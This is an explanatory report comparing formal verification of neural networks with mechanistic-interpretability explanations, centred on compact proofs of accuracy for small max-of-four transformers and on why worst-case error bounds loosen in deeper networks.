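# Formal verification and heuristic explanations of neural networks: what each guarantees and what it costs

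## What verification and explanation each provide

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by an automatic training process. Programmers decide the overall layout, but nobody writes down the rules for turning an input into an answer. Two fields of research try to establish what a finished network does. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a network satisfies a stated property, either on every input in a stated set or on average over a stated distribution of inputs. The proof establishes one precise claim but may not explain why it is true. *Mechanistic interpretability* reverse-engineers the network's numbers into an account of the algorithm it runs. Such an account tries to explain why the network behaves as it does, usually without proof.

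### Networks and specifications

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a sequence of *layers*. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of *weights*, adds some constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit that produces one of these results is a *neuron*, and the neurons' values on a particular input are the network's *activations*. In an image classifier, the last layer gives one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the answers are mostly right. The weights then stay fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

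Proving anything about a neural network requires a *specification*, an exact statement of what should be true of the network and for which inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the general form: for a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of the output, ψ(f(x)) must hold for every x in X. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove this. In practice, it looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ, and proves the specification by showing that none exists.

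The most studied specification is local, meaning that it covers only inputs close to one given input. For a photograph that the network correctly labels "panda", X contains every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a small amount ε, and ψ is the condition that the label is still "panda". Researchers care about this property because attackers can often flip the label with a change too slight for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule such changes out because there are too many images to check. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and even if each can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 1,400 digits.

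A global specification concerns the whole input space. One example is that the network's average accuracy, over all the inputs its task allows, is at least some number b. A few wrong answers do not refute this claim. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses proofs of such bounds for a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Other global specifications allow no exceptions. In control engineering, a network may have to certify safety correctly at every state a machine can reach.

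Local and global proofs both have limits that better verifiers won't remove. A local proof about one photograph establishes nothing about the next. A global proof needs a mathematical description of the input space, which is easy to give for lists of integers, but nobody has one for photographs of pandas.

### Soundness, completeness and bounds

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it settles every claim given enough time. Durand (2025) explains in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* that no fully automatic tool can have both properties for ordinary software, because of a 1953 theorem on the undecidability of program behaviour. The theorem does not apply to a ReLU network of fixed size, which consists of finitely many linear pieces that a program could in principle check one by one. But verifying ReLU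 networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Many tools therefore keep soundness but give up completeness, returning either "verified" or "unknown".

The main method in these tools is *bound propagation*, which starts from the range that each input may take and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. For example, suppose a neuron takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, as input and computes z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.4 before its ReLU. Both pixels start at 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. z is smallest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, which gives 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.4. It is largest when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, which gives 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.6. Since the ReLU turns negatives into zero, its output r lies between 0 and 0.6.

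The ranges so far are exact, but they become loose when a later layer combines quantities that depend on the same inputs. Suppose the next layer computes y = r − z, and the specification requires that y never exceed 0.5. Plain interval arithmetic doesn't track the dependence of r on z. It combines the largest r with the smallest z to get an upper bound of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the verdict is "unknown". In fact, r reaches 0.6 only when z does too, and y never exceeds 0.4.

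CROWN, a more careful form of bound propagation, keeps track of the dependence by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. When z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), here 0.6z + 0.24. Subtracting z gives y ≤ 0.24 − 0.4z. This bound is at most 0.4, reached at z = −0.4, which proves the specification. The line is still an approximation, since at z = 0 it allows r to be 0.24 when the true value is 0. That slack didn't prevent the proof in this one-neuron example, but in a deep network slack accumulates from many neurons.

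The choice between intervals and lines matters a lot in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's bounds with intervals at some intermediate neurons to save memory. This moved the final lower bounds by up to 5.64 on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. The bounds remained sound, but bounds that loose will rarely prove anything. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) is more positive about over-approximation in general, saying that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

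When the bounds are too loose to decide, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. In the example, it would treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so y is exactly 0 in one case and exactly −z in the other, and no approximation is needed. However, the number of cases can double with each neuron whose input could be either positive or negative. Tools therefore compute bounds for each case and split it further only when those bounds are still too loose. This procedure is called branch-and-bound.

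A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers if the program implements the method incorrectly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. In its main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The counts ranged from one, for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955, for a tool whose developer traced some of these answers to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs.

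Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a network running on a computer rounds at every step, so it may classify an input very close to a decision boundary differently than exact arithmetic would. Some tools analyse the floating-point code instead, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit of what these tools can handle.

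### How large a network current verifiers can handle

A network's parameter count (the number of weights and constants) is by itself a misleading measure of how hard the network is to verify. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Those specifications ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values, and there is far less to bound when only one pixel varies.

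The same tool, α,β-CROWN, did worse on vision transformers roughly two thousand times smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. It proved 123 of 200 specifications with a limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool reported all 200 as proved, but that result deserves caution. The test's creators had filtered out most cases with known counterexamples, so, as Ladner and colleagues point out, the test may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

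Verifiers have still improved quickly. In *Formal XAI*, a 2025 talk on proving explanations correct, Bassan reports that they could handle under 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025, but that they still can't be applied to state-of-the-art models. The transformer results are consistent with this, since those networks are tiny compared with any language model in use.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

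Mechanistic interpretability researchers look inside a network for parts whose function they can recognise, whereas verification starts with a specific claim and checks whether it holds. A *circuit* is a part of the network that researchers claim is responsible for a given behaviour. In one image classifier, some neurons in an early layer respond to curved edges, and neurons in a later layer detect curves more reliably. The weights that connect an early curve detector to a later one form a small circuit, and their pattern suggests how the later neuron uses the earlier one's output.

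Researchers usually test such a claim with *ablation*. They replace a component's activations with zero, their average over many inputs, or values from a different input, and observe how the network's behaviour changes. The circuit was probably involved if overwriting it destroys the behaviour, and probably enough if the behaviour survives overwriting everything else. Ablation experiments are the standard evidence for an explanation's *faithfulness*, the degree to which it matches what the network computes. This evidence covers only the inputs and replacement values that the researcher chose.

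ARC uses the curve circuit to show how far such an explanation is from a guarantee. A formal proof about the late detector would have to rule out every other influence on it, including a hypothetical "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the early detector's signal. Interpretability researchers reasonably assume that no such neuron exists unless somebody finds one, but a proof can't rest on that assumption.

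### Two meanings of "heuristic explanation"

Researchers who work on verified explanations call any explanation of a model's decision "heuristic" if it comes without proof. They usually criticize *attribution methods*, techniques such as LIME that score each input feature by its importance. For a photograph labelled "beagle", LIME might highlight the dog's face, but it doesn't prove that the face alone would have produced the label. Bassan warns that we can't trust a model if we can't trust the method used to explain it.

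ARC uses "heuristic explanation" to mean a mathematical argument that gives a best estimate of some quantity, assuming no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For example, no one has proved how often the digit 0 occurs in the decimal expansion of π, but treating the digits as random gives an estimate of one in ten. If someone discovered a pattern in the digits, a new argument would include that pattern and might give a different estimate. The rest of this report uses the term only in this sense.

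### Three ways to combine them

An explanation can shorten a proof. One way to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A bound of 0% needs no work. Proofs that use an understanding of the weights fall between these extremes, and in the experiments that ARC describes, more understanding gave a better bound for the same length of proof. The bound is certain even if the interpretation that inspired the proof was partly wrong, and a poor interpretation only makes the bound looser or the proof longer.

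ARC doubts that this can work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between the network's parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which approximates the error terms that a proof would bound. The resulting estimate tends to be closer to the true value than the proved bound is, but it is not certain, since unnoticed structure could make it wrong.

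The remaining combination uses a verifier to check an explanation. Suppose the explanation of a label is a set of pixels. The claim that these pixels suffice is itself a specification, which the verifier can check by trying to prove that the label never changes when these pixels are held fixed and all the others vary within a stated range. Bassan describes a procedure that frees features one at a time and keeps each one free only if the verifier can still prove the label. The resulting guarantee covers one decision within one range of variation, and it does not show how the network used the pixels. Researchers have begun to extend the same idea from pixels to circuits.

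### Four meanings of "performance"

Results in this area are easy to misread because "performance" can refer to four quantities. One is *resource use*, the time and memory that a proof, an estimate or an explanation takes. It can be high even for modest networks. α,β-CROWN exceeded a 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of the 60,000 robustness tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Another is *bound tightness*, how close a proved bound is to the true value. If a network is right on 90% of inputs and a proof establishes that it is right on at least 60%, the bound is two thirds of the true accuracy.

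Explanations also differ in *size or coverage*. A set of ten pixels that provably fixes a label is more informative than a set of five hundred, and an account of a circuit is more useful if it covers most of the behaviour rather than a small part. The network's *task accuracy* can fall when developers train it to be easier to verify or explain.

Improving a network on some of these measures can make it worse on another. A classifier that answers "panda" to every image is useless, but it is trivial to verify. The bound on its robustness is exact, and the smallest set of pixels that guarantees its answer is the empty set. Durand encountered a milder form of this problem when training networks for formal explainability. If a network is robust to changes in every feature, a formal explanation of its decision cannot single out any of them. He therefore enforced robustness on only some of the features.

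## Proving a network's accuracy from an understanding of its weights

Understanding how a network works can greatly reduce the computation needed to prove how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that output the largest of four integers. ARC funded the study and discusses these proofs in its post. The networks are small enough to run on every possible input, so the accuracy each proof guarantees can be compared with the true accuracy.

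### What the proofs consist of

All the theorems in the study have the same form. Let M be the network, t an input, l the correct label for t, and D a probability distribution over inputs and labels. A scoring function f compares the network's output with the label. Each theorem then has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where E is the average over pairs (l, t) drawn from D. In words, the network's average score is at least b. The template allows any scoring function and any distribution. In the study, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D gives every possible input the same probability, so b is a lower bound on the share of all inputs that the network gets right.

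A proof has two parts, which Gross and colleagues call C and Q. C is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that, for every network with the same architecture, this number never exceeds the network's average score. Running C on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound, b, on its average score. The bound holds even if the researcher has misunderstood that network.

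The full proof consists of Q and a trace of C, which records every step C takes when run on the network's weights. Q is short compared with even a list of the weights, so the proof is roughly as long as the trace. Gross and colleagues therefore measure proof length by the amount of computation C requires. They report how this amount grows with the size of the network and the input, and they estimate how many floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and so on) C needs for the networks they trained.

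C sets the unexplained parts to whichever values reduce accuracy most, a form of ablation that Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. If the network still gets an input right in this worst case, it must get it right with the real values. A proof can't rely on the usual replacement values, such as zeros or averages, because the real values might reduce accuracy more.

Finding the worst values for each input separately could take longer than running the network. The proofs save time by grouping many inputs and finding one worst case that covers the group. This worst case can combine the least favourable features of several inputs, so it need not be a real input. Combining features this way takes less computation but makes the bound looser.

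### The task and the network

Each input is a sequence of four integers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest of them. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four because they could not feasibly check every input for longer sequences. They trained 151 networks, each from a different random seed and on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks were correct on 99.92% of all inputs.

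The network is a transformer with a single *attention head*, the component that combines information from different positions in a sequence. It turns each integer, or *token*, into a vector of 32 numbers and adds another vector that depends on the token's position. The head then gives each of the four positions an attention score, which depends on the last token in the sequence, called the *query token*. The softmax function converts these scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The head uses these weights to average the four positions' contributions to 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The query token also contributes to the output scores through a path that bypasses the head. The network has no other layers and only 8,320 weights.

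Every step except the softmax is a matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply the weights together into a few tables that are easier to read. The 64-by-64 *attention table* lists the attention score that each query token gives to each token in the sequence. The *copying table*, of the same size, lists how much attending to each token raises each output score. The *direct-path table* lists what each query token adds to each output score by itself. Two smaller tables list the effects of position.

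### How the network finds the largest number

The network attends more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues worked this out by examining one of the 151 networks closely, then confirmed it with summary statistics for all of them.

In the attention table, the scores hardly depend on the query token but rise by about 1.24 on average each time the attended token increases by 1. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each token gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the token one below it. In the copying table, attending to a token mainly raises the output score for that token, which ends up about 21.7 higher than the others on average. The smallest tokens, up to about 6, are an exception, but this hardly affects accuracy because only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of them.

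The remaining tables matter much less. Entries in the direct-path table have an average size of about 2.5. Position changes the attention scores by about 0.3 on average, and when Gross and colleagues set this effect to zero, accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

In the sequence 12, 38, 40, 5, with average values for the tables, the token 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38, so their shares are roughly 92% and 8%. The tokens 12 and 5 get almost none. After copying, the output score for 40 is about 18 higher than the score for 38, far more than the direct path or the position effects normally contribute.

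These measurements do not rule out that small effects, each harmless on average, combine to produce a wrong answer on many inputs.

### Checking every input

The simplest proof is brute force, in which C runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs and returns the exact accuracy, 0.9992. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. That figure looks too high, because it implies about 8 million operations per input, and one pass through a network of this size should take tens of thousands. If so, the published numbers overstate the other proofs' reduction in computation by a factor of about a hundred. The reduction would still be very large, since the proof with the next highest operation count takes about 2²⁵, or 34 million.

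### The cubic proof

The next proof is called *cubic* because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It removes the need to run the network on most inputs by showing that a small set of inputs covers the rest.

The network is right on a given input if, for every wrong answer, the wrong answer's output score minus the right answer's is negative. The head's contribution to this difference is an average over the four positions, weighted by attention. An average can't exceed its largest member, so placing all the attention on the worst position gives an upper limit. The resulting accuracy bound would be 0%, however, because a network that gives no attention to the largest token can't identify it. To get a better bound, the proof has to use the fact that the tokens determine the attention weights.

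It does this with *pure sequences*, which contain only the largest token, the query token, and at most one other distinct token. The sequence 12, 38, 40, 5 is mixed, because it contains both 12 and 38 in addition to the largest token, 40, and the query token, 5. Replacing 38 with 12, or 12 with 38, gives the pure sequences 12, 12, 40, 5 and 38, 38, 40, 5. Gross and colleagues prove that the head's contribution for a mixed sequence lies between its contributions for such pure sequences, a property they call convexity.

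The example shows how this works. Suppose that attending to 40 lowers the wrong answer 38 by 20 relative to the right answer, and that attending to 38 raises it by 20. The token 38 gets 0.084 times as much attention as 40, and the attention to 12 and 5 is small enough to ignore. The head's contributions are then:

- for 12, 12, 40, 5: −20
- for 12, 38, 40, 5: (−20 + 0.084 × 20) / 1.084 ≈ −16.9
- for 38, 38, 40, 5: (−20 + 2 × 0.084 × 20) / 1.168 ≈ −14.2

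If the network passes the check on both pure sequences, it must also be right on the mixed one, so C can skip it.

The tokens in a pure sequence can still come in several orders. Position barely matters in these networks, so C uses the worst-case position effects instead of checking every order. This leaves 178,816 cases to check, about 1% of the number of inputs, with one case for each combination of largest token, query token, third token and number of copies of the third token. Each check also takes little compute, because C computes the tables once and reuses them.

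C then converts these checks into a count of inputs. Suppose the largest token is 40, the query token is 5, and the other three positions hold one 40 and two smaller tokens. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences. If the check succeeds when the third token is anything from 0 to 38 but fails when it is 39, the network is certainly right whenever both smaller tokens are at most 38, which covers 3 × 39² = 4,563 sequences. C counts the other 237 as errors, though many probably are not, since a sequence like 12, 39, 40, 5 may be easier for the network than 39, 39, 40, 5.

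The cubic proof gives an average lower bound on accuracy of 0.953 across the 151 networks, about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. It relies mainly on the insight that the network consists of a few separate paths in which position hardly matters.

The same method also works on longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 integers. For 20 integers, they estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes. Its accuracy bounds averaged 94.1% for 5 integers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20.

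### The sub-cubic proofs

The other hundred proof strategies are *sub-cubic*, meaning the computation they need grows more slowly than the cube of the number of tokens. They can't try every combination of largest token, query token and third token, so they rely more on an understanding of how the network works.

C needs fewer checks partly because attention increases with the size of a token. A token far below the largest gets so little attention that its exact identity makes almost no difference. For each combination of largest token, query token and number of smaller tokens, C therefore takes a minimum gap g and runs a single check covering all sequences in which the smaller tokens are at least g below the largest. In this check, the smaller tokens draw as much attention and favour a wrong answer as strongly as any allowed token could, even if no single token does both. If the network passes,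 C counts all these sequences as right. It counts sequences with a smaller gap as wrong.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest token typically favours the right answer by at least 7. Attending to a smaller token can favour some wrong answer by about 43, but the network gives that token less attention. This reduces the harm to about 13 when the gap between the two tokens is 1, about 1.1 when it is 3 and about 0.3 when it is 4. The proof needed a minimum gap, mostly between 1 and 5, and left out sequences with smaller gaps, which made up about 6.9% of all inputs.

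C saves more time by working out the worst cases for different parts of the network separately. Combining the copying table with the direct path exactly would take one sum for every combination of largest token, query token and output, or 64³ = 262,144 sums. C can instead find, for each output, the most that any query token adds, and then add that maximum to the copying table. This takes about 2 × 64² = 8,192 steps. The drawback is that C assumes the worst query token for every input, including the many that have a harmless one.

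### The mean+diff trick

When two quantities depend on the same variable, taking the worst case of each separately can make a bound too loose to be useful. Section 1 described a similar problem, in which interval arithmetic discarded the connection between a neuron's input and its output. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness with what they call the *mean+diff trick*.

Suppose we want a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. The obvious method is to add the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g. But these two minima may occur at different values of y, and no real case has two values of y at once. The trick is useful when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z. It splits g into its average over z, which depends only on y, and a small remainder. It then moves the average into the term with f:

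min(f + g) ≥ min over x, y of [f(x, y) + average of g(y, ·)] + min over y, z of [g(y, z) − average of g(y, ·)]

For example, let each variable take two values:

| | y = A | y = B |
|---|---|---|
| f, for the two values of x | 12, 13 | 0, 1 |
| g, for the two values of z | −9, −7 | 2, 2 |
| average of g | −8 | 2 |

The true minimum of f + g is 2, at y = B. The obvious method adds the minimum of f, which is 0 in column B, to the minimum of g, which is −9 in column A, for a bound of −9. With the trick, f plus the average of g is at least 12 − 8 = 4 in column A and at least 0 + 2 = 2 in column B, so its minimum is 2. The remainders are −1 and 1 in column A and zero in column B, so their minimum is −1. The bound is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. If f + g were the right answer's lead over a wrong one, the trick would prove that the network is right, but the obvious method would not.

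Both bounds are valid for any f and g, but the trick helps only when the averaged variable matters little. Interpreting these networks shows that attention hardly depends on the query token, so the main sub-cubic proof averages over query tokens when it combines attention with the other parts of the network. It proves an average accuracy of 0.702. Without the trick, the bound falls to 0.349 for about the same number of operations.

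### Costs and bounds compared

The hundred sub-cubic strategies combine ten ways of handling the attention table with five ways of handling the direct path, and each combination can be used with or without the mean+diff trick in the final step. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102. The table gives the averages that Gross and colleagues report for the main strategies. In the complexity formulas, v is the number of possible tokens (64), k is the sequence length (4) and d is the vector length (32).

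| Proof | How the cost grows | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, no mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 2¹³ |
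| Low-rank attention and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 2¹³ |

The low-rank proofs rely on the attention table being close to *rank one*. In a rank-one table, every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so 64 + 64 = 128 numbers determine all 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition splits any table into rank-one pieces and gives the size of each. The attention table's largest piece has a size of about 7,800, and the next about 13. The largest piece is easy to interpret because it is nearly constant across query tokens and increases with the size of the token attended to. C can compute this piece exactly and put a worst-case limit on the rest without multiplying out the whole table.

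This lowers the accuracy bound only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.675, as long as C can use enough operations to limit the rest. The quadratic proofs use even fewer operations for that limit, and their bound falls by more than half because small errors compound when C treats each matrix separately.

On networks this small, the low-rank and quadratic proofs don't save any operations over the main sub-cubic proof. They could save operations only on larger networks, and even there the savings would be limited, because every formula in the table below the cubic proof contains the term v²d. Part of that term comes from multiplying out the copying table, and Gross and colleagues found no way to do this with fewer operations. They connect this failure to a gap in their interpretation. They know that the head copies tokens, but not how it copies 64 different tokens through vectors of only 32 numbers.

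### Does more understanding give a better proof?

To test whether shorter proofs use more understanding, Gross and colleagues propose measuring understanding by *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure that the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so each of the 2²⁴ inputs could have any 64 output scores, which gives 2³⁰ parameters. The cubic proof assumes that the five tables fully determine the network's behaviour. Three tables have 4,096 entries and two have 256, which gives 12,800 parameters, or about 2¹⁴.

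Gross and colleagues find that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, and they describe the correlation as suggestive. Most of the correlation seems to come from the huge gap between the brute-force proof and all the others. Among the sub-cubic proofs in their table, the relationship disappears. The low-rank attention proof has half as many unexplained dimensions as the main sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many operations.

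Across all the strategies, the proofs that use more of the interpretation have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a shorter description of the network leaves out more detail, and the proof must allow for the worst case wherever detail is missing. A fairer test would be to compare proofs of the same length and check whether the bound is tighter when the interpretation fits the network better.

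The rank-one description of attention fits some of the 151 networks better than others, which makes that comparison possible. Gross and colleagues measured the fit by dividing the size of the largest piece of the attention table by the size of the second largest. They applied the same proof strategies to every network, and within each strategy, networks with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for a strategy that bounds the rest of the attention table using its largest singular value, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in bound tightness (R² = 0.41).

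This result supports the claim that faithful interpretations give better proofs, but the effect is modest. The ratio has a standard deviation of about 130 across networks, and on the fitted line a difference of that size changes bound tightness by only about 0.026. For longer sequences and a larger set of tokens, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. The evidence is also correlational, because the networks differ only by random seed and nobody deliberately changed the ratio.

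Comparing proofs can also reveal something about the network. For example, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row in C weakens the bound very little, which shows that the direct path hardly depends on the query token. However, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insights. They had reverse-engineered the network before they wrote the proofs.

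### What remains unproved

The paper contains the argument Q but not the traces of C. To accept the bound of 0.702, a reader has to check the mathematics and also trust that the code for C is correct and ran correctly. The paper proves the cubic theorem in detail but only sketches the proof of the main sub-cubic theorem.

Rounding leaves another gap, because Q is about exact real numbers. A finished proof would need a limit ε on the rounding error in C, and a limit ε′ on how much rounding changes the network's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy would then be b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect that existing verification methods can supply these limits, but leave that to future work.

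The operation counts also leave out the search for the proof. The main sub-cubic proof needs a table of gaps, and the simplest way to find suitable gaps takes longer than brute force, although Gross and colleagues think this method would be easy to speed up. They also count the operations needed to check a singular value decomposition but not those needed to find it. This is the usual way to measure a proof, since anyone can check it later without repeating the search. But producing the first proof for a new network also requires the search, including the human work of interpreting the weights.

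## Why proofs loosen as unexplained errors accumulate

The max-of-K proofs that use the least computation lose more than half of their accuracy bound because they allow for errors far larger than any the network makes. Gross and colleagues described attention by its largest pieces and found no usable pattern in the small remainder. They call such a remainder *structureless error*. It barely affects the network's answers, but a proof has to show this, which is hard to do with little computation.

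### A remainder of 1.85 and a bound of 97

The attention table is the product of four matrices. The first represents the query tokens, the next two belong to the attention head, and the last represents the tokens attended to. Gross and colleagues removed the one or two most important rank-one pieces from each matrix and computed the effect of those pieces exactly. The rest of each matrix looks like random noise, and the proof has to bound the product of these four leftover matrices.

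Softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, so the proof needs a limit on how much two entries in any row of the remainder can differ. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the largest such difference is just under 1.85. The network divides scores by √32 before the softmax, which reduces this difference to about 0.33, well below the average gap of 1.24 between neighbouring tokens.

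Finding the value 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices. A shorter proof treats them separately, using what Gross and colleagues call the *max row-diff trick*. Each row of a product AB is a weighted sum of the rows of B, with weights from the corresponding row of A. The spread of the new row (its largest entry minus its smallest) therefore can't exceed the sum of the spreads of B's rows, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. This bound ignores the signs of the weights. If the weights are 1 and −1 and both rows of B are (3, 1), the weighted sum is (0, 0), which has spread 0, but the bound is 2 + 2 = 4.

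Applying the rule through all four matrices gives a limit of 97, more than 50 times the true value. Gross and colleagues also tried other methods on the same remainder:

| Method | Limit on the row difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices and measure | 1.85 (exact) |
| Remove more rank-one pieces, multiply partly, then use the row-diff trick | 5.67 |
| Multiply partly, then use the row-diff trick | 7.94 |
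| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Frobenius norm (root of the summed squares) of the full product | 17 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 |
| Row-diff trick through all four matrices | 97 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 |

The methods that multiply matrices before measuring them stay within about ten times the true value, while those that measure each matrix first are off by a factor of 23 or more.

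Dividing the error limit of 97 by √32 gives about 17. An error that large could cancel the attention advantage of a token over one that is 14 smaller, and the largest number is at least 14 above every smaller number in only about 40% of inputs. This explains most of the drop in the accuracy bound on this network, from 0.64 to 0.29, when Gross and colleagues replaced partial multiplication with the trick applied across all four matrices.

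The remainder is not pure noise, however. When Gross and colleagues filled the four leftover matrices with random numbers of similar size, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are also larger for larger tokens, perhaps because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the other numbers, so a little noise does less harm. Calling the remainder "structureless" therefore means only that researchers have not worked out its structure, and a better interpretation might shrink it.

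### Why worst cases multiply

Four 2-by-2 matrices that contain only 1s and −1s show how the gap between the true error and its limit grows. Written row by row, they are A = (1, 1; 1, −1), B = (1, −1; 1, 1), C = (1, 1; −1, 1) and D = (1, −1; −1, −1). If a proof records the size of the entries but not their signs, the limit doubles with each multiplication, because every entry of a product is a sum of two terms.

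| Product | Entries | Typical size (root mean square) | Limit without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1; 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 2, 0; 0, −2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| ABC | 2, 2; 2, −2 | 2 | 4 |
| ABCD | 0, −4; 4, 0 | 2.8 | 8 |

The true entries grow more slowly because some positive and negative terms cancel. But a proof that doesn't use the signs can't establish a limit below 8, because if all four matrices contained only 1s, nothing would cancel and every entry of the product would be 8.

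The gap widens with the size of the matrices. A sum of n terms of size 1 can reach n, but with random signs its typical size is √n. The max-of-K network uses vectors of 32 numbers, so each multiplication makes a limit of this kind about √32 ≈ 5.7 times looser, and three multiplications make it about 180 times looser. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, each multiplication would make it 64 times looser. The row-diff trick gives a tighter limit because it uses the size of each entry, but it has the same weakness.

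Multiplying the matrices out could avoid the problem, and it takes far less computation than checking every input. Daniel Filan raises this option in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview with the lead researcher of the max-of-K study. Gross agrees that multiplication is practical when nothing comes between the matrices. But a nonlinear step between them, such as a ReLU, sets different values to zero on different inputs, so no single product describes the network on all of them. The proof then has to either follow each input separately, which is brute force, or use bounds that discard the signs.

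### ARC's argument against proofs for large networks

ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal for the same reason. A proof must cover every interaction between a network's parts, even incidental ones, and each interaction adds an error term. Showing that these terms stay small would require proving a lack of structure, which ARC considers hard in general.

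A proof, by its nature, has to cover every interaction. Gross accepts this and compares it to explaining how a person grows. An ordinary explanation describes the growth processes, but a proof would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts as a lethal poison. The requirement is a little weaker for claims about average accuracy, since the proof can count some inputs as errors instead of showing that the model handles them correctly, as the sub-cubic proofs do.

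Whether most interactions are incidental is an empirical question. Many are in the max-of-K network, since removing the effect of position on attention slightly improves accuracy. Larger networks may differ. Gross expects much of the noise that reaches one circuit to come from other useful circuits. That noise would be incidental to the first circuit's behaviour but not to the network as a whole.

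ARC gives examples from several fields to support the claim that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Besides the digits of π, it cites the Collatz conjecture, that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The conjecture is unproved, and natural generalisations of it are undecidable. Computer scientists also can't prove that certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data into short codes, behave as randomly as they seem to.

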